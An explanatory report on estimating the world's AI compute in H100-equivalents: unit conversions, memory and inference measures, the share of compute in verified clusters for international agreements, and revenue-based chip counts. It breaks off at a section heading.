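# Measuring world AI compute in H100-equivalents and the share held in secured clusters

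## What is being measured, and why

World AI compute is the combined capacity of the specialised processors used worldwide to train and run AI models. These processors differ widely in speed, so analysts express the total in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same capacity. The H100 was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Epoch AI is a research institute that collects data on AI, and much of what the public knows about the world total comes from it.

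A second quantity is the fraction of this compute in clusters under outside scrutiny or physical protection. A cluster is verified if its owner has reported it to an authority and someone other than the owner has checked its chip count or use. A cluster is secured if its operator protects its chips against theft, tampering or removal to a stated standard, though some writers use "secured" to mean verified. The verified share is the compute in verified clusters divided by the world stock at the same date.

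### Chips, clusters and data centres

An AI chip is a processor that its maker builds or mainly sells for AI work in data centres, such as an Nvidia GPU (graphics processing unit) or a Google TPU (tensor processing unit). GPUs were first made for video games, but they suit AI because they perform huge numbers of simple arithmetic operations at once, and training a model consists mostly of such operations. The operations use floating-point numbers, the format in which computers store fractions and decimals. One addition or multiplication of two such numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

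FLOP, a count of operations, is easy to mix up with FLOP/s, the rate at which they are done. The two are related as distance is to speed. Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?* puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An H100 peaks at about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, the low-precision format that Epoch AI uses for its comparisons. At that speed, one H100 would need more than 300 years to do the training, and 100,000 would need a little over a day. Both times are minimums, because real training runs fall well short of peak speed and often use slower, more precise arithmetic.

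Developers gather AI chips into clusters, which are sets of chips at one site, networked so that they can work on one task. Clusters sit in data centres, which the US Energy Information Administration defines as buildings, or distinct parts of buildings, that mainly hold servers together with their power, cooling and network systems. Many data centres hold no AI chips, so the number of data centres is a poor measure of AI compute. According to Construction Physics, a typical AI data centre has around 100,000 H100e, and a very large one has a million or more.

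### The stock and the yearly addition

The world stock is all the AI compute that exists on a given date, and the yearly addition is the amount added over twelve months. People use "the growth of AI compute" to mean the growth of either one, but the rates differ. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during 2025, while the compute added that year was 2.7 times the compute added in 2024.

The stock tripled to 20 million H100e in 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million arrived that year. If makers had delivered another 13 million in 2026, the stock would have risen by about two thirds even with no growth in annual deliveries. The last two years of shipments make up most of the stock, so an error in last year's delivery figure distorts the total far more than an error in the 2022 figure. For the same reason, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the dataset behind the world figure, does not deduct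 chips that owners have retired.

### Sold, installed, in use, planned

Suppose that by 31 December a hypothetical cloud company has received chips totalling 100,000 H100e since its founding. It has scrapped 5,000. Another 20,000 are in crates or in racks that the local utility has yet to connect, which leaves 75,000 working and powered. Customers' jobs occupy 60,000 of these on an average day. The company has also announced a campus for another 300,000, due to open in 2028.

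| Count | What goes into it | Total (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Sold | Everything delivered to date | 100,000 |
| Installed | Chips in working racks with power | 75,000 |
| In use | Chips running a job | 60,000 |
| Planned | Chips announced but not delivered | 300,000 |

Adding the planned campus to past deliveries gives 400,000, more than six times the compute in use. Strictly, the company's part of the world stock is 95,000, which is everything sold minus what it has scrapped. Cumulative sales are usually used as a proxy for the stock because nobody has good worldwide data on scrapping.

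The gap between chips sold and chips installed is large in reality too. Epoch AI tries to count chips that makers have delivered, "not necessarily already online in a data center". It can only infer from the installation delay how much of the 20 million H100e was running at the end of 2025. If a chip takes one quarter to go from delivery to operation, the compute running at the end of December equals what makers had sold by the end of September, about 16 million H100e. If it takes two quarters, the figure is about 12 million. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by the end of that year that it took weeks, which supports the shorter delay. But Nvidia may book a sale to a server manufacturer before any cloud company receives the machine, which would lengthen the delay.

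This uncertainty also affects any share of the world total. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100e at the end of 2025. That is between 20% and 30% of operating compute, depending largely on the assumed delay between a chip's sale and its operation. A verified share would also depend on this delay, since inspectors mostly count chips in racks, while the world total is mostly based on chips sold.

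Counting planned compute as existing compute causes cruder errors. Construction Physics cites an estimate that Meta's 5-gigawatt campus in Louisiana will hold over 4 million H100e when complete. That is a fifth of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025, but it should not be included in totals of existing compute until the chips arrive. Some published totals are hard to read as counts of existing chips. Voronoi, a data graphics website, has credited ten countries with far more AI compute than chipmakers had sold, and its accompanying text doesn't explain the excess.

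"In use" is also ambiguous because the user of a chip is often not its owner. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025 but owned very little of it. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100e, to Anthropic. Adding the compute xAI owns to the compute Anthropic uses would therefore count Colossus 1 twice.

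### Who needs the numbers

Forecasters of AI progress want the world total because it limits how long the leading developers can keep growing faster than everyone else. In a deliberately naive illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they can grow only about as fast as the world makes chips, unless chip production itself accelerates. That would take an economic transformation, because yearly capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion. If the two companies start from 15%, the low end of Epoch AI's range for them, they reach this limit about a year later.

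Officials who run export controls need to know where chips are as well as how many exist. One US rule from the end of the Biden administration set limits as shares of a company's compute. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), a cloud company with a special authorisation had to keep at least 75% of its advanced compute in "Tier 1" countries (the United States and close allies) and could place no more than 7% in any single "Tier 2" country. A company with a million H100e installed could have put up to 70,000 in one Gulf state, for example. To enforce these limits, the government would have needed a reliable count of each company's installed compute at home and abroad. The Trump administration had removed the rule by May 2025, as TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs* reported.

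Congress turned to tracking the chips themselves. As introduced, the Chip Security Act would have required location verification on every covered chip before export. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a lighter version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), this version requires chipmakers to tighten their checks against diversion to China and report to the Commerce Department, but does not require them to build in tracking. In *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Eastland reported in early December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill, which was not yet law, to the annual defence package.

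The third group is people who design international agreements to limit large-scale training. They focus on chips because the other ingredients of AI, data and algorithms, are easy to copy and hard to see. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* argues for this focus because compute is physical, so outsiders can detect, measure and deny access to it, and because one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. The Board, whose views are its own, not the UN's, lists the total number of AI chips in use as something a verification system could track.

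This group needs to know the verified share as well as the total, because an agreement binds in practice only the compute that its inspectors can account for. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, split the inspectors' job into three parts: stopping misuse at sites they already monitor, making sure that new chips go only to such sites, and finding existing chips that nobody has disclosed. They expect the search for existing chips to fail first, and if it does, "the regime monitors only the compute that actors choose to show". Inspectors could then stop all misuse at the sites they monitor and still miss a forbidden training run elsewhere. The smaller the verified share, the more compute could be available for such a run.

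The total and the share have to go together, because the quantity of real interest is what remains:

unaccounted compute = world stock × (1 − verified share)

With a stock of 20 million H100e and a verified share of 90%, 2 million H100e remain unverified. That is enough for twenty sites of 100,000 H100e or two hundred sites of 10,000. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites may start to miss facilities smaller than about 10,000 H100e. If the stock triples and the share stays at 90%, the unverified amount grows to 6 million, and an inspectorate that reported only the share would not show this growth. Much of the unverified compute would belong to ordinary companies that no inspector had yet visited, so it would not necessarily be hidden.

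Coverage today is far below 90%, even on the much weaker test of whether a cluster is documented. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI's public catalogue of large data centres covers about 15% of the world total. (They give that total as 20.2 million chips, but the number appears to be Epoch AI's figure in H100e, not a count of physical chips.) Researchers know the catalogued sites from permits, company papers and satellite images, which doesn't mean an authority has checked them.

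A given amount of compute outside secured clusters is more worrying if its owners can pool it. A draft treaty, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Article V Chip Consolidation*, comes with a fairly hopeful assessment that sites above 100,000 H100e are hard to hide, that intelligence services can probably find sites down to around 10,000, and that states could require a report on every cluster larger than 16 H100s. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points to progress in distributed training, which lets many data centres work as one, so two hundred small sites might do the work of a few big ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) accepts that this makes searching for large buildings less effective, but argues that whistleblowers and custody records for each chip could still expose a scattered effort. If that is right, the secured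 share has to be measured largely by tracking chips, with satellite images as a supplement.

Owners also have reasons to resist having their compute counted. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even basic facts such as a site's location or capacity could reveal strategic information. A low verified share might therefore reflect secrecy about permitted work.

### Who does the counting

We have found no official census of the world's AI chips. The closest US equivalent is a survey of data centres' energy use by the Energy Information Administration, which announced plans in April 2026 for its first mandatory questionnaire to data centres, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (2026). The OECD maps only the compute that public cloud companies offer for hire, because there is often no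 public data on private clusters and government-funded facilities, according to its *The geography of AI compute*. Vili Lehdonvirta of the Oxford Internet Institute and his colleagues drew a similar map and found that GPUs were concentrated in only 30 countries, TIME reported.

The world totals come from a few private groups. Epoch AI publishes linked estimates of chip sales, chip ownership (*AI Chip Owners*) and, since September 2026, the compute used by five leading developers. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, forecasts GPU shipments and data-centre spending, as in *How to Price a GPU Loan*. Omdia, a market research company, estimates deliveries of particular chips, including Amazon's, and Bernstein, a brokerage, estimates deliveries of Huawei's. The AI Futures Project published a forecast of world compute in April 2025 as part of its AI 2027 scenario, and Europe 2031's *Compute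 Forecast* builds on it to project regional shares up to 2031.

These groups use one another's estimates. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) describes how Epoch AI builds its figures from company accounts and from estimates by SemiAnalysis, Omdia and Bernstein, so two published totals may match only because both used the same analyst. Official numbers do not always settle disagreements. For Huawei's output of AI chips in 2025, SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 and Bernstein 700,000, while the US Commerce Department said 200,000. You et al. estimate about 800,000 and suspect that the government's figure covers only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain.

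## Converting different chips into H100-equivalents

Epoch AI converts a stock of chips into H100-equivalents with one formula, which it applies to each type of chip before adding up the results:

H100e = number of chips × the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ 1,979 trillion

A chip's value in H100-equivalents (H100e) is its peak speed divided by the H100's. The speeds are on-paper figures, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), so nobody has to test the chips. For example, Amazon's Trainium2 peaks at 1,299 trillion operations per second and the H100 at 1,979 trillion, so one Trainium2 counts as 1,299 ÷ 1,979 = 0.66 H100e. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's campus in Indiana had about 700,000 of these chips at the end of 2025, or roughly 470,000 H100e.

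Chipmakers list several peak speeds for the same chip, and using the wrong one can change the H100-equivalent count by a factor of two or more.

### Precision and sparsity

Every number in an AI model takes up a fixed number of bits. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 values, eight bits 256, and four bits only 16. Shorter numbers need less memory and smaller circuits, so a chip can usually do twice as many operations per second each time the length halves. An H100 peaks at about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers. The H100 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which has no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic. Nvidia added them in the next generation, Blackwell.

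Storing numbers in fewer bits increases rounding error. Developers have mostly trained models in 16-bit arithmetic and have moved part of the work to 8-bit. Inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests, tolerates more rounding, so 8-bit and 4-bit formats are common there. But the cloud provider GMI Cloud warns that a chip's 4-bit speed is only useful if the software can use it and the model stays accurate enough. Eight-bit speed is therefore a reasonable common measure, since nearly all AI chips now on sale support 8-bit arithmetic and both training and inference use it. Some older chips, such as Nvidia's A100, have 8-bit circuits for whole numbers only. The formula includes whole-number arithmetic too, so it uses "operations" instead of FLOP.

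Nvidia also lists two speeds for each format, dense and sparse. The sparse speed is twice the dense one because Nvidia's chips since the A100 can skip multiplications by zero when two of every four neighbouring weights in the model are zero. Few developers of large models prune them to fit this pattern, so analysts use the dense figure. The H100 has a dense speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second and a sparse speed of 3,958 trillion. Nvidia's B200 has a dense speed of 4,500 trillion and a sparse speed of 9,000 trillion. Dividing the B200's sparse speed by the H100's dense speed gives 4.5 H100e instead of the correct 2.3. The same mistake produces a larger error for Amazon's Trainium2, whose listed sparse speed is four times its dense speed.

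A conversion can also be wrong because it divides by the speed of the wrong version of the H100. Nvidia sells the chip both as a module for large servers, with a peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second, and as a slower plug-in card, with a peak of 1,513 trillion. A comparison by Dataku puts the card's speed next to the module's memory bandwidth and power draw, so it lists the B200 as 2.97 times as fast as an H100, when it is 2.27 times as fast as the module.

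### Eight chips and a mixed fleet

The table converts eight common chips, with the H100 for comparison. The speeds are the makers' published dense figures, rounded. Huawei's are the least certain, because published values for the Ascend 910C's 16-bit speed range from about 750 to 800 trillion operations per second. The 8-bit speed in the table is twice the lower value. The conversion doesn't use memory size or bandwidth (how much data the chip can read from its memory per second), but they matter for the objections to it.

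| Chip | Maker | Peak 8-bit speed (trillion per second) | H100e per chip | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Nvidia | 624 | 0.32 | 80 | 2.0 |
| H20 | Nvidia | 296 | 0.15 | 96 | 4.0 |
| H100 | Nvidia | 1,979 | 1.00 | 80 | 3.35 |
| H200 | Nvidia | 1,979 | 1.00 | 141 | 4.8 |
| B200 | Nvidia | 4,500 | 2.27 | 180 | 8.0 |
| GB300 | Nvidia | 5,000 | 2.53 | 288 | 8.0 |
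| TPU v7 | Google | 4,614 | 2.33 | 192 | 7.4 |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | 1,299 | 0.66 | 96 | 2.9 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | about 1,500 | 0.76 | 128 | 3.2 |

Two of Epoch AI's published totals allow a rough check on these ratios. *Is a compute crunch coming?* counts 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s as of the fourth quarter of 2025. At 2.53 H100e each, these chips come to 8.6 million H100e, or 43% of the 20 million sold by then, compared with Epoch AI's own figure of "roughly 40%". *Data Insights* puts Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at about 800,000 chips and 2 million H100e. That makes 2.5 H100e per chip, slightly more than the 2.33 in the table. Rounding or a few newer chips in the mix could explain the gap.

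A hypothetical company has 100,000 chips: 30,000 A100s, 40,000 H200s, 10,000 Trainium2s and 20,000 GB300s. The first column of results uses the standard formula, the second uses 16-bit speeds for both the chip and the H100, and the third uses the measure in US export rules, explained below.

| Chips | 8-bit (H100e) | 16-bit (H100s) | Export-rule measure (H100s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 A100 | 9,500 | 9,500 | 9,500 |
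| 40,000 H200 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| 10,000 Trainium2 | 6,600 | 6,700 | 6,700 |
| 20,000 GB300 | 50,500 | 50,500 | 75,800 |
| Total | 106,600 | 106,700 | 132,000 |

The total is close to one H100e per chip, but individual chips vary widely. The GB300s are a fifth of the chips and supply 47% of the compute, while the A100s are 30% of the chips and supply 9%. A mistake about the newest chips therefore distorts the total the most. If the company's accountant entered the sparse speed for the GB300s alone, the total would rise from about 107,000 to 157,000 H100e.

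### 16-bit speed and total processing performance

Switching to 16 bits changes almost nothing here, because nearly every chip in the fleet slows down by the same factor as the H100. The exceptions are chips that run no faster at 8 bits, such as Google's older TPU v4. It peaks at 275 trillion operations per second in both formats, so it is worth 0.14 H100s at 8 bits and 0.28 at 16 bits. Switching to 16 bits would therefore double the total for a fleet made up of such chips, but it would make little difference to a world total that consists mostly of recent chips.

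US export rules use another measure, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak dense speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. A multiplication and the addition that follows it count as two operations, as they do on datasheets. The H100's 8-bit speed gives a score of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Its 16-bit speed gives practically the same score, because the speed halves when the bit length doubles. In the rules of October 2023, the main threshold was 4,800, which the A100 just exceeds with 4,992. A lower tier began at 2,400 for chips that packed enough performance into a given area. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market, scores just under that, at 2,368.

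If a chip supports several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest product of bit length and trillions of operations per second. The GB300 performs 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives 40,000, and 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, which gives 60,000. Its TPP is therefore 3.8 times the H100's, although its 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times as high. The GB200 performs 10,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second and scores 40,000 at both bit lengths.

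TPP at least counts lower-precision operations for less. Some marketing comparisons use each chip's speed in its fastest format, regardless of precision. On that basis, a GB300 would be worth 15,000 ÷ 1,979 = 7.6 H100s, and the invented company would have 208,000 H100s, nearly double the standard result.

### What peak speed leaves out

The simplest objection to the formula is that it ignores memory. The H200 has the same processor as the H100, but 141 GB of memory instead of 80 GB and about 43% more memory bandwidth. The formula counts both chips as exactly 1.00 H100e, yet customers pay for the extra memory because it lets them run larger models and serve more users at once.

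The value of bandwidth depends on the job. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* recommends a standard way to estimate it, called the roofline model. A chip can work no faster than its circuits allow, and no faster than data arrives from memory:

attainable speed = the smaller of (peak speed) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte read)

On a job that performs 100 operations for every byte it reads, an H100 can do at most 335 trillion operations per second, or 17% of its peak, because it reads 3.35 trillion bytes per second. An H200 can do 480 trillion. The H20 reads fast enough for 400 trillion, but its peak is 296 trillion. It therefore does 88% as much work as an H100 on this job, although it counts as only 0.15 H100e under the formula. An H100 reaches its peak only on jobs with about 590 or more operations per byte.

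Training and reading a long prompt usually sit near the high end of this scale. Writing an answer sits lower because, for each new token (a word or piece of a word), the chips have to read a large part of the model from memory but do little arithmetic with it. Operators raise the number of operations per byte by handling many users' requests together, but each user then waits longer.

The trade-off between total output and speed per user is large. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) cites published tests of Vera Rubin, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell. With 1,536 simultaneous requests, one system produced 48,929 tokens per second, about 32 for each user. With five requests, a system of the same class produced 804 tokens per second, or 161 for each user. The first system's total output was 61 times higher, though the chips had the same peak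 speed.

Chip memory has improved more slowly than computing speed. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that computing speed doubled every 2.3 years, memory bandwidth every 4.1 years and memory size about every four years. Over ten years, these rates would multiply speed by 20 and bandwidth by only about five. These trends suggest that peak speed overstates the performance of new chips relative to older ones, at least on jobs that depend on memory.

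Recent tests often find the opposite, partly because of the links between chips. Nvidia connects 72 GB200s or GB300s in one rack (the NVL72) so tightly that they can share a model almost like a single machine. A usual H200 server has eight GPUs. SemiAnalysis has run the same models on both generations, and the results vary enormously with the model:

- On Kimi K2.5 and its close successors, which have about 1 trillion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model), SemiAnalysis measured 2.1 to 2.5 times as many tokens per chip from the B300 as from the H200. The B300 is the version of the GB300 for eight-GPU servers. The formula puts it at 2.3 to 2.5 H100e, so it does well here.
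- On Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison* gives 8,117 tokens per second per chip for a GB200 rack and 70 for the H200. That is a ratio of 116, when the formula gives 2.5.

The two tests differ in more than the model, but memory probably explains much of the gap. At 4 bits per parameter, Kimi K3's weights alone take up 1.4 TB. Eight H200s have 1.13 TB in total, so the operator has to spread the model over several servers and send data across slower links. A GB200 rack has more than 13 TB, so it can hold the whole model. The smaller Kimi models need about 0.5 TB and fit comfortably in one H200 server.

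Two chips worth the same number of H100e can also perform differently because of memory. In SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar*, the GB300 delivered up to 2.83 times the throughput of the GB200 on a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. SemiAnalysis attributes this to the GB300's larger memory, which allowed a more efficient layout of the model that would not fit on the GB200 rack. That is a best case. The results in NVIDIA's *数据中心深度学习的推理性能*, a page of standard benchmarks, work out to only 19% to 28% more throughput per chip for the GB300 on three language models.

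Software also affects how much compute a chip delivers. SemiAnalysis' *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (2025) tracked the fraction of the H100's peak speed used in training a GPT-3-sized model. Between January and December 2024, that fraction rose on the same chips from 34% to 54% in 16-bit arithmetic and from 29.5% to 39.5% in 8-bit. The December figures also suggest that 8-bit training was only about 1.5 times as fast as 16-bit training, compared with twice as fast on the datasheet. At 39.5% of peak 8-bit speed, 100,000 H100s would need about three days for GPT-4's estimated training compute, compared with a little over one day at full speed.

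Converting chips by peak performance is inaccurate when they reach different fractions of their peak. If every chip reached 40%, the ratios between chips would stay the same despite the low utilisation, but the fraction differs between makers. SemiAnalysis found that AMD's chips were competitive with Nvidia's when the software used only some of the main techniques for faster inference, but fell behind when it combined 4-bit arithmetic with two ways of dividing the work among many chips. Better AMD software could narrow that gap without new hardware.

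The best argument for keeping peak speed as the standard is that nearly every chip has a datasheet figure that does not change after the sale, whereas a measured speed holds only for one model, one software version and one acceptable waiting time. To add up millions of chips by measured speed, an analyst would first have to assume what workload each one was running.

### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

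Epoch AI has now made such a decision for agentic inference, in which a model works through a task in many steps, such as writing and testing a program, and repeatedly refers back to a long record of its earlier steps. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced the Inference Performance Index (IPI) on 9 November. Its unit is the GB300, so a chip with half a GB300's modelled capacity scores 0.5.

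The Russian technology site iXBT's *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* describes the assumed workload. Each request includes 262,000 tokens of earlier text, already processed and cached, and the model handles about 1,000 new tokens. The index estimates how many such requests a chip can serve at once. Memory size limits how many cached records fit on the chip, and bandwidth limits how quickly the chip can read them. Li's model also accounts for the links between chips and for low-precision arithmetic. Tests on real coding sessions suggest that including these factors is sensible. SemiAnalysis calls agentic inference "inherently a systems problem" because operators have to move cached records between chips and send each request to where its record is stored.

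By this measure, one GB300 equals eight H200s, which is a higher ratio than for any single specification on the datasheet at 8-bit precision. The GB300 has 2.5 times the H200's peak 8-bit speed, twice its memory and 1.7 times its bandwidth.

Li (2026) used the index to estimate the growth in capacity of all AI chips sold worldwide, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, published in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* on 18 November. Li found that cumulative capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, while peak 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold. At these rates, inference capacity would double in about five and a half months and 8-bit capacity in nearly nine. The average H100e sold by mid-2026 could therefore serve about 1.8 times as many agentic requests as the average one sold by mid-2025.

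Blackwell chips account for most of the difference. By mid-2026 they made up 50% of the world's 8-bit capacity but about 73% of its agentic inference capacity. The B300 and GB300 supplied about 47 percentage points of that share, and the older B200 and GB200 supplied another 26. Google's TPU v7 had about 14%, and all other AI chips sold to date made up the remaining 13%. These shares imply that one H100e of Blackwell 8-bit capacity provides about 2.7 times as much agentic inference capacity as one H100e of other chips.

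Epoch AI expects this growth to slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agentic capacity as those sold a year earlier, and the existing stock can't keep growing 4.6-fold a year if additions grow only 3.3-fold. The step from Hopper to Blackwell was also unusually large. In Epoch AI's model, capacity per chip rises eightfold from the H200 to the GB300, but only about 2.2-fold from the GB300 to the VR200, which belongs to the Vera Rubin generation.

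The 90% interval for the 4.6 estimate runs from 4.2 to 5.1. iXBT reports that this range reflects uncertainty about deliveries and the mix of hardware, so it would not cover an error in the index itself. There is some evidence of such an error. When Epoch AI tested the index on Kimi K3, a GB300 reached only about half the modelled throughput. The index describes what the hardware could do and does not account for how mature the software is.

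If the throughput model overstated every chip's capacity by a factor of two, the error would cancel and the growth rate would not change. Growth would be overstated if the model overrated only the newest chips. Suppose the B300 and GB300 have half their modelled capacity, the estimates for other chips are right, and hardly any B300s or GB300s had shipped by mid-2025. The mid-2026 total would then fall by nearly a quarter, and growth in agentic capacity would drop from 4.6-fold to about 3.5-fold, still faster than growth in 8-bit capacity. The error could also run the other way, since SemiAnalysis found that the H200 did extremely badly on Kimi K3. If the H200 falls further short of its modelled throughput than the GB300 does, a ratio of eight is too low for Kimi K3.

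A deeper limitation is that the index assumes one workload. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) points out that the balance between arithmetic, memory bandwidth and memory size varies substantially between agents, depending on the model and the task. A chatbot with short conversations needs much less memory per user than a coding agent with 262,000 tokens of history, so the GB300's lead over the H200 may be much smaller for the chatbot. The 4.6-fold growth is therefore an estimate for long agentic tasks, not for AI compute in general.

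### Choosing a unit

8-bit H100e are the best of these units for estimating the size of a possible training run. Training depends heavily on arithmetic, and peak speed gives a firm upper limit on the run's size, which analysts can then reduce by a realistic fraction, such as 30% to 50%. The limit is about half as high for a developer that trains in 16-bit arithmetic. Most published world totals are also in 8-bit H100e, so a company's or country's share has to be calculated in the same unit.

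The IPI, though imperfect, is better for estimating how many agents the world's chips could run at once, but it would be a poor guide to training. TPP is the right measure for deciding whether a particular chip falls under an export rule. It is less suitable as a unit for totals because it counts the GB300 at its 4-bit speed, which most training cannot use.

The choice can change a verified share dramatically. Imagine a country with 60,000 AI chips, where inspectors have checked 40,000 H200s and have yet to see 20,000 GB300s:

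| Unit | Verified share |
|---|---|
| Number of chips | 67% |
| 8-bit H100e | 44% |
| TPP | 35% |
| Agentic inference (IPI) | 20% |

A government that wanted to look compliant could correctly quote the 67%, and a rival could reply, also correctly, with the 20%. The 44% figure is the most relevant to an agreement that limits training, and the 20% figure is the most relevant to one that limits how many AI agents a state can run.

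Inspectors can keep all of these options open by recording how many chips of each model they have checked and converting the counts later. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* argues that even this is too coarse, because the same chips can have very different capabilities in two configurations. It gives the example of splitting inference between one group of chips for the arithmetic-heavy phase and another for the memory-heavy phase. This is a fair point, but an operator could change some of these settings in software after the inspectors leave. Memory size and the physical links between chips are harder to alter, so they are more useful additions to an inspector's record.

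## Counting chips from sales and production

Calculating a total in H100e requires knowing how many chips of each model exist, but most chipmakers don't publish this. Publicly traded chipmakers do report their revenue every quarter, so Epoch AI estimates most of its world total by dividing chipmakers' revenue by the prices of their chips.

### From revenue to chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the calculation for Nvidia, which sells more AI compute than all other makers combined:

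1. Take the revenue that Nvidia reports from data-centre computing products in a quarter.
2. Split it among the chip models on sale.
3. Divide each model's revenue by its average price to get a number of chips.
4. Multiply each number by the model's value in H100e and add up the models.
5. Do the same for every quarter since the start of 2022 and add up the quarters.

Revenue is the most reliable of these inputs. Nvidia reports computing and networking revenue separately, so an analyst can leave out most cables and switches. Computing revenue rose from $11.3 billion in the fiscal year to January 2023 to $38.9 billion the next year and $102.3 billion the year after. It was $111.0 billion in the nine months to October 2025. Epoch AI assumes that 1% to 5% of this revenue comes from software and cloud services and the rest from hardware.

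The split among chip models is less certain, because Nvidia reveals it only in occasional remarks to investors. For example, it said that Blackwell chips made up nearly 70% of computing revenue in the quarter to April 2025, and that the newer B300 had reached two thirds of Blackwell sales by the quarter to October. Epoch AI estimates the split for periods between these remarks, and rounds some minor products, such as the L40, down to zero.

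Prices are even harder to estimate because large buyers negotiate them in private. The one good check for the Hopper generation comes from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said the company had sold 4 million Hopper GPUs outside China for $100 billion, which works out at $25,000 each. Press and analyst reports put the H100 at $20,000 to $40,000, but some give the price of the GPU alone and others give the price per GPU of a whole server. Nvidia also sells complete servers, so part of its computing revenue comes from other components. Epoch AI doesn't model servers separately and instead makes its price ranges wide enough to allow for them.

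An error in splitting revenue among chip models can matter as much as an error in price, because a dollar buys much more compute with some models than with others. At Epoch AI's reference prices, $1 billion buys about 68,000 H100e of B200s, 59,000 of B300s, 40,000 of H100s or 12,000 of H20s. An analyst who wrongly attributed $1 billion of B200 revenue to the H100 would undercount compute by about 28,000 H100e, even if the total revenue and prices were correct.

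### One Nvidia quarter

The table covers July to September 2025, using the chip counts and prices from Epoch AI's January 2026 table. The revenue column is the number of chips multiplied by the price. Revenue for these months can't be taken directly from Nvidia's accounts, because Nvidia's fiscal quarters end about a month after the calendar quarters. To convert fiscal quarters to calendar quarters, Epoch AI assumes that sales ran at a constant rate within each fiscal quarter.

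| Model | Revenue ($ billion) | Price per chip | Chips | H100e per chip | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 23.3 | $43,000 | 541,000 | 2.53 | 1,367,000 |
| B200 | 12.8 | $37,000 | 347,000 | 2.53 | 877,000 |
| H100 and H200 | 3.2 | $25,000 | 127,000 | 1.00 | 127,000 |
| H20 | 0.2 | $12,000 | 17,000 | 0.15 | 3,000 |
| Total (rounded) | 39.5 | | 1,032,000 | | 2,373,000 |

The B200 counts as 2.53 H100e here instead of its usual 2.27, because most B200s ship in GB200 systems, which Nvidia rates about 10% faster. The about one million chips Nvidia sold in the quarter added 2.4 million H100e to the world total.

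These are central values, but Epoch AI's model uses ranges for the uncertain inputs: $38,000 to $49,000 for a GB300, $33,000 to $42,000 for a GB200, and $22,000 to $30,000 for a Hopper chip sold in 2025. A Monte Carlo simulation picks a random value from each range, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this many times. The median result is the estimate, and the middle 90% of results form the 90% interval.

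The B300's $23.3 billion in revenue corresponds to 612,000 chips if the program draws a price of $38,000, and to 475,000 if it draws $49,000. The published 90% interval is slightly wider, from 461,000 to 638,000, because other inputs are also uncertain.

Huang's remarks can be used to check the whole Nvidia model. He said that by October 2025 Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper and 6 million Blackwell GPUs outside China. Huang counted the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell package separately, so his 6 million GPUs are 3 million chips by the usual count. Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million Hopper and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. If Huang's numbers are right and all the Blackwell chips were of the standard kind, the model is too low by about 0.9 million H100e, or 8% of its estimate for these chips. The true gap could be smaller if a larger share of the Blackwell chips were the cheaper,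 weaker variants that Nvidia also sold, because these add less compute per chip.

### Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese makers

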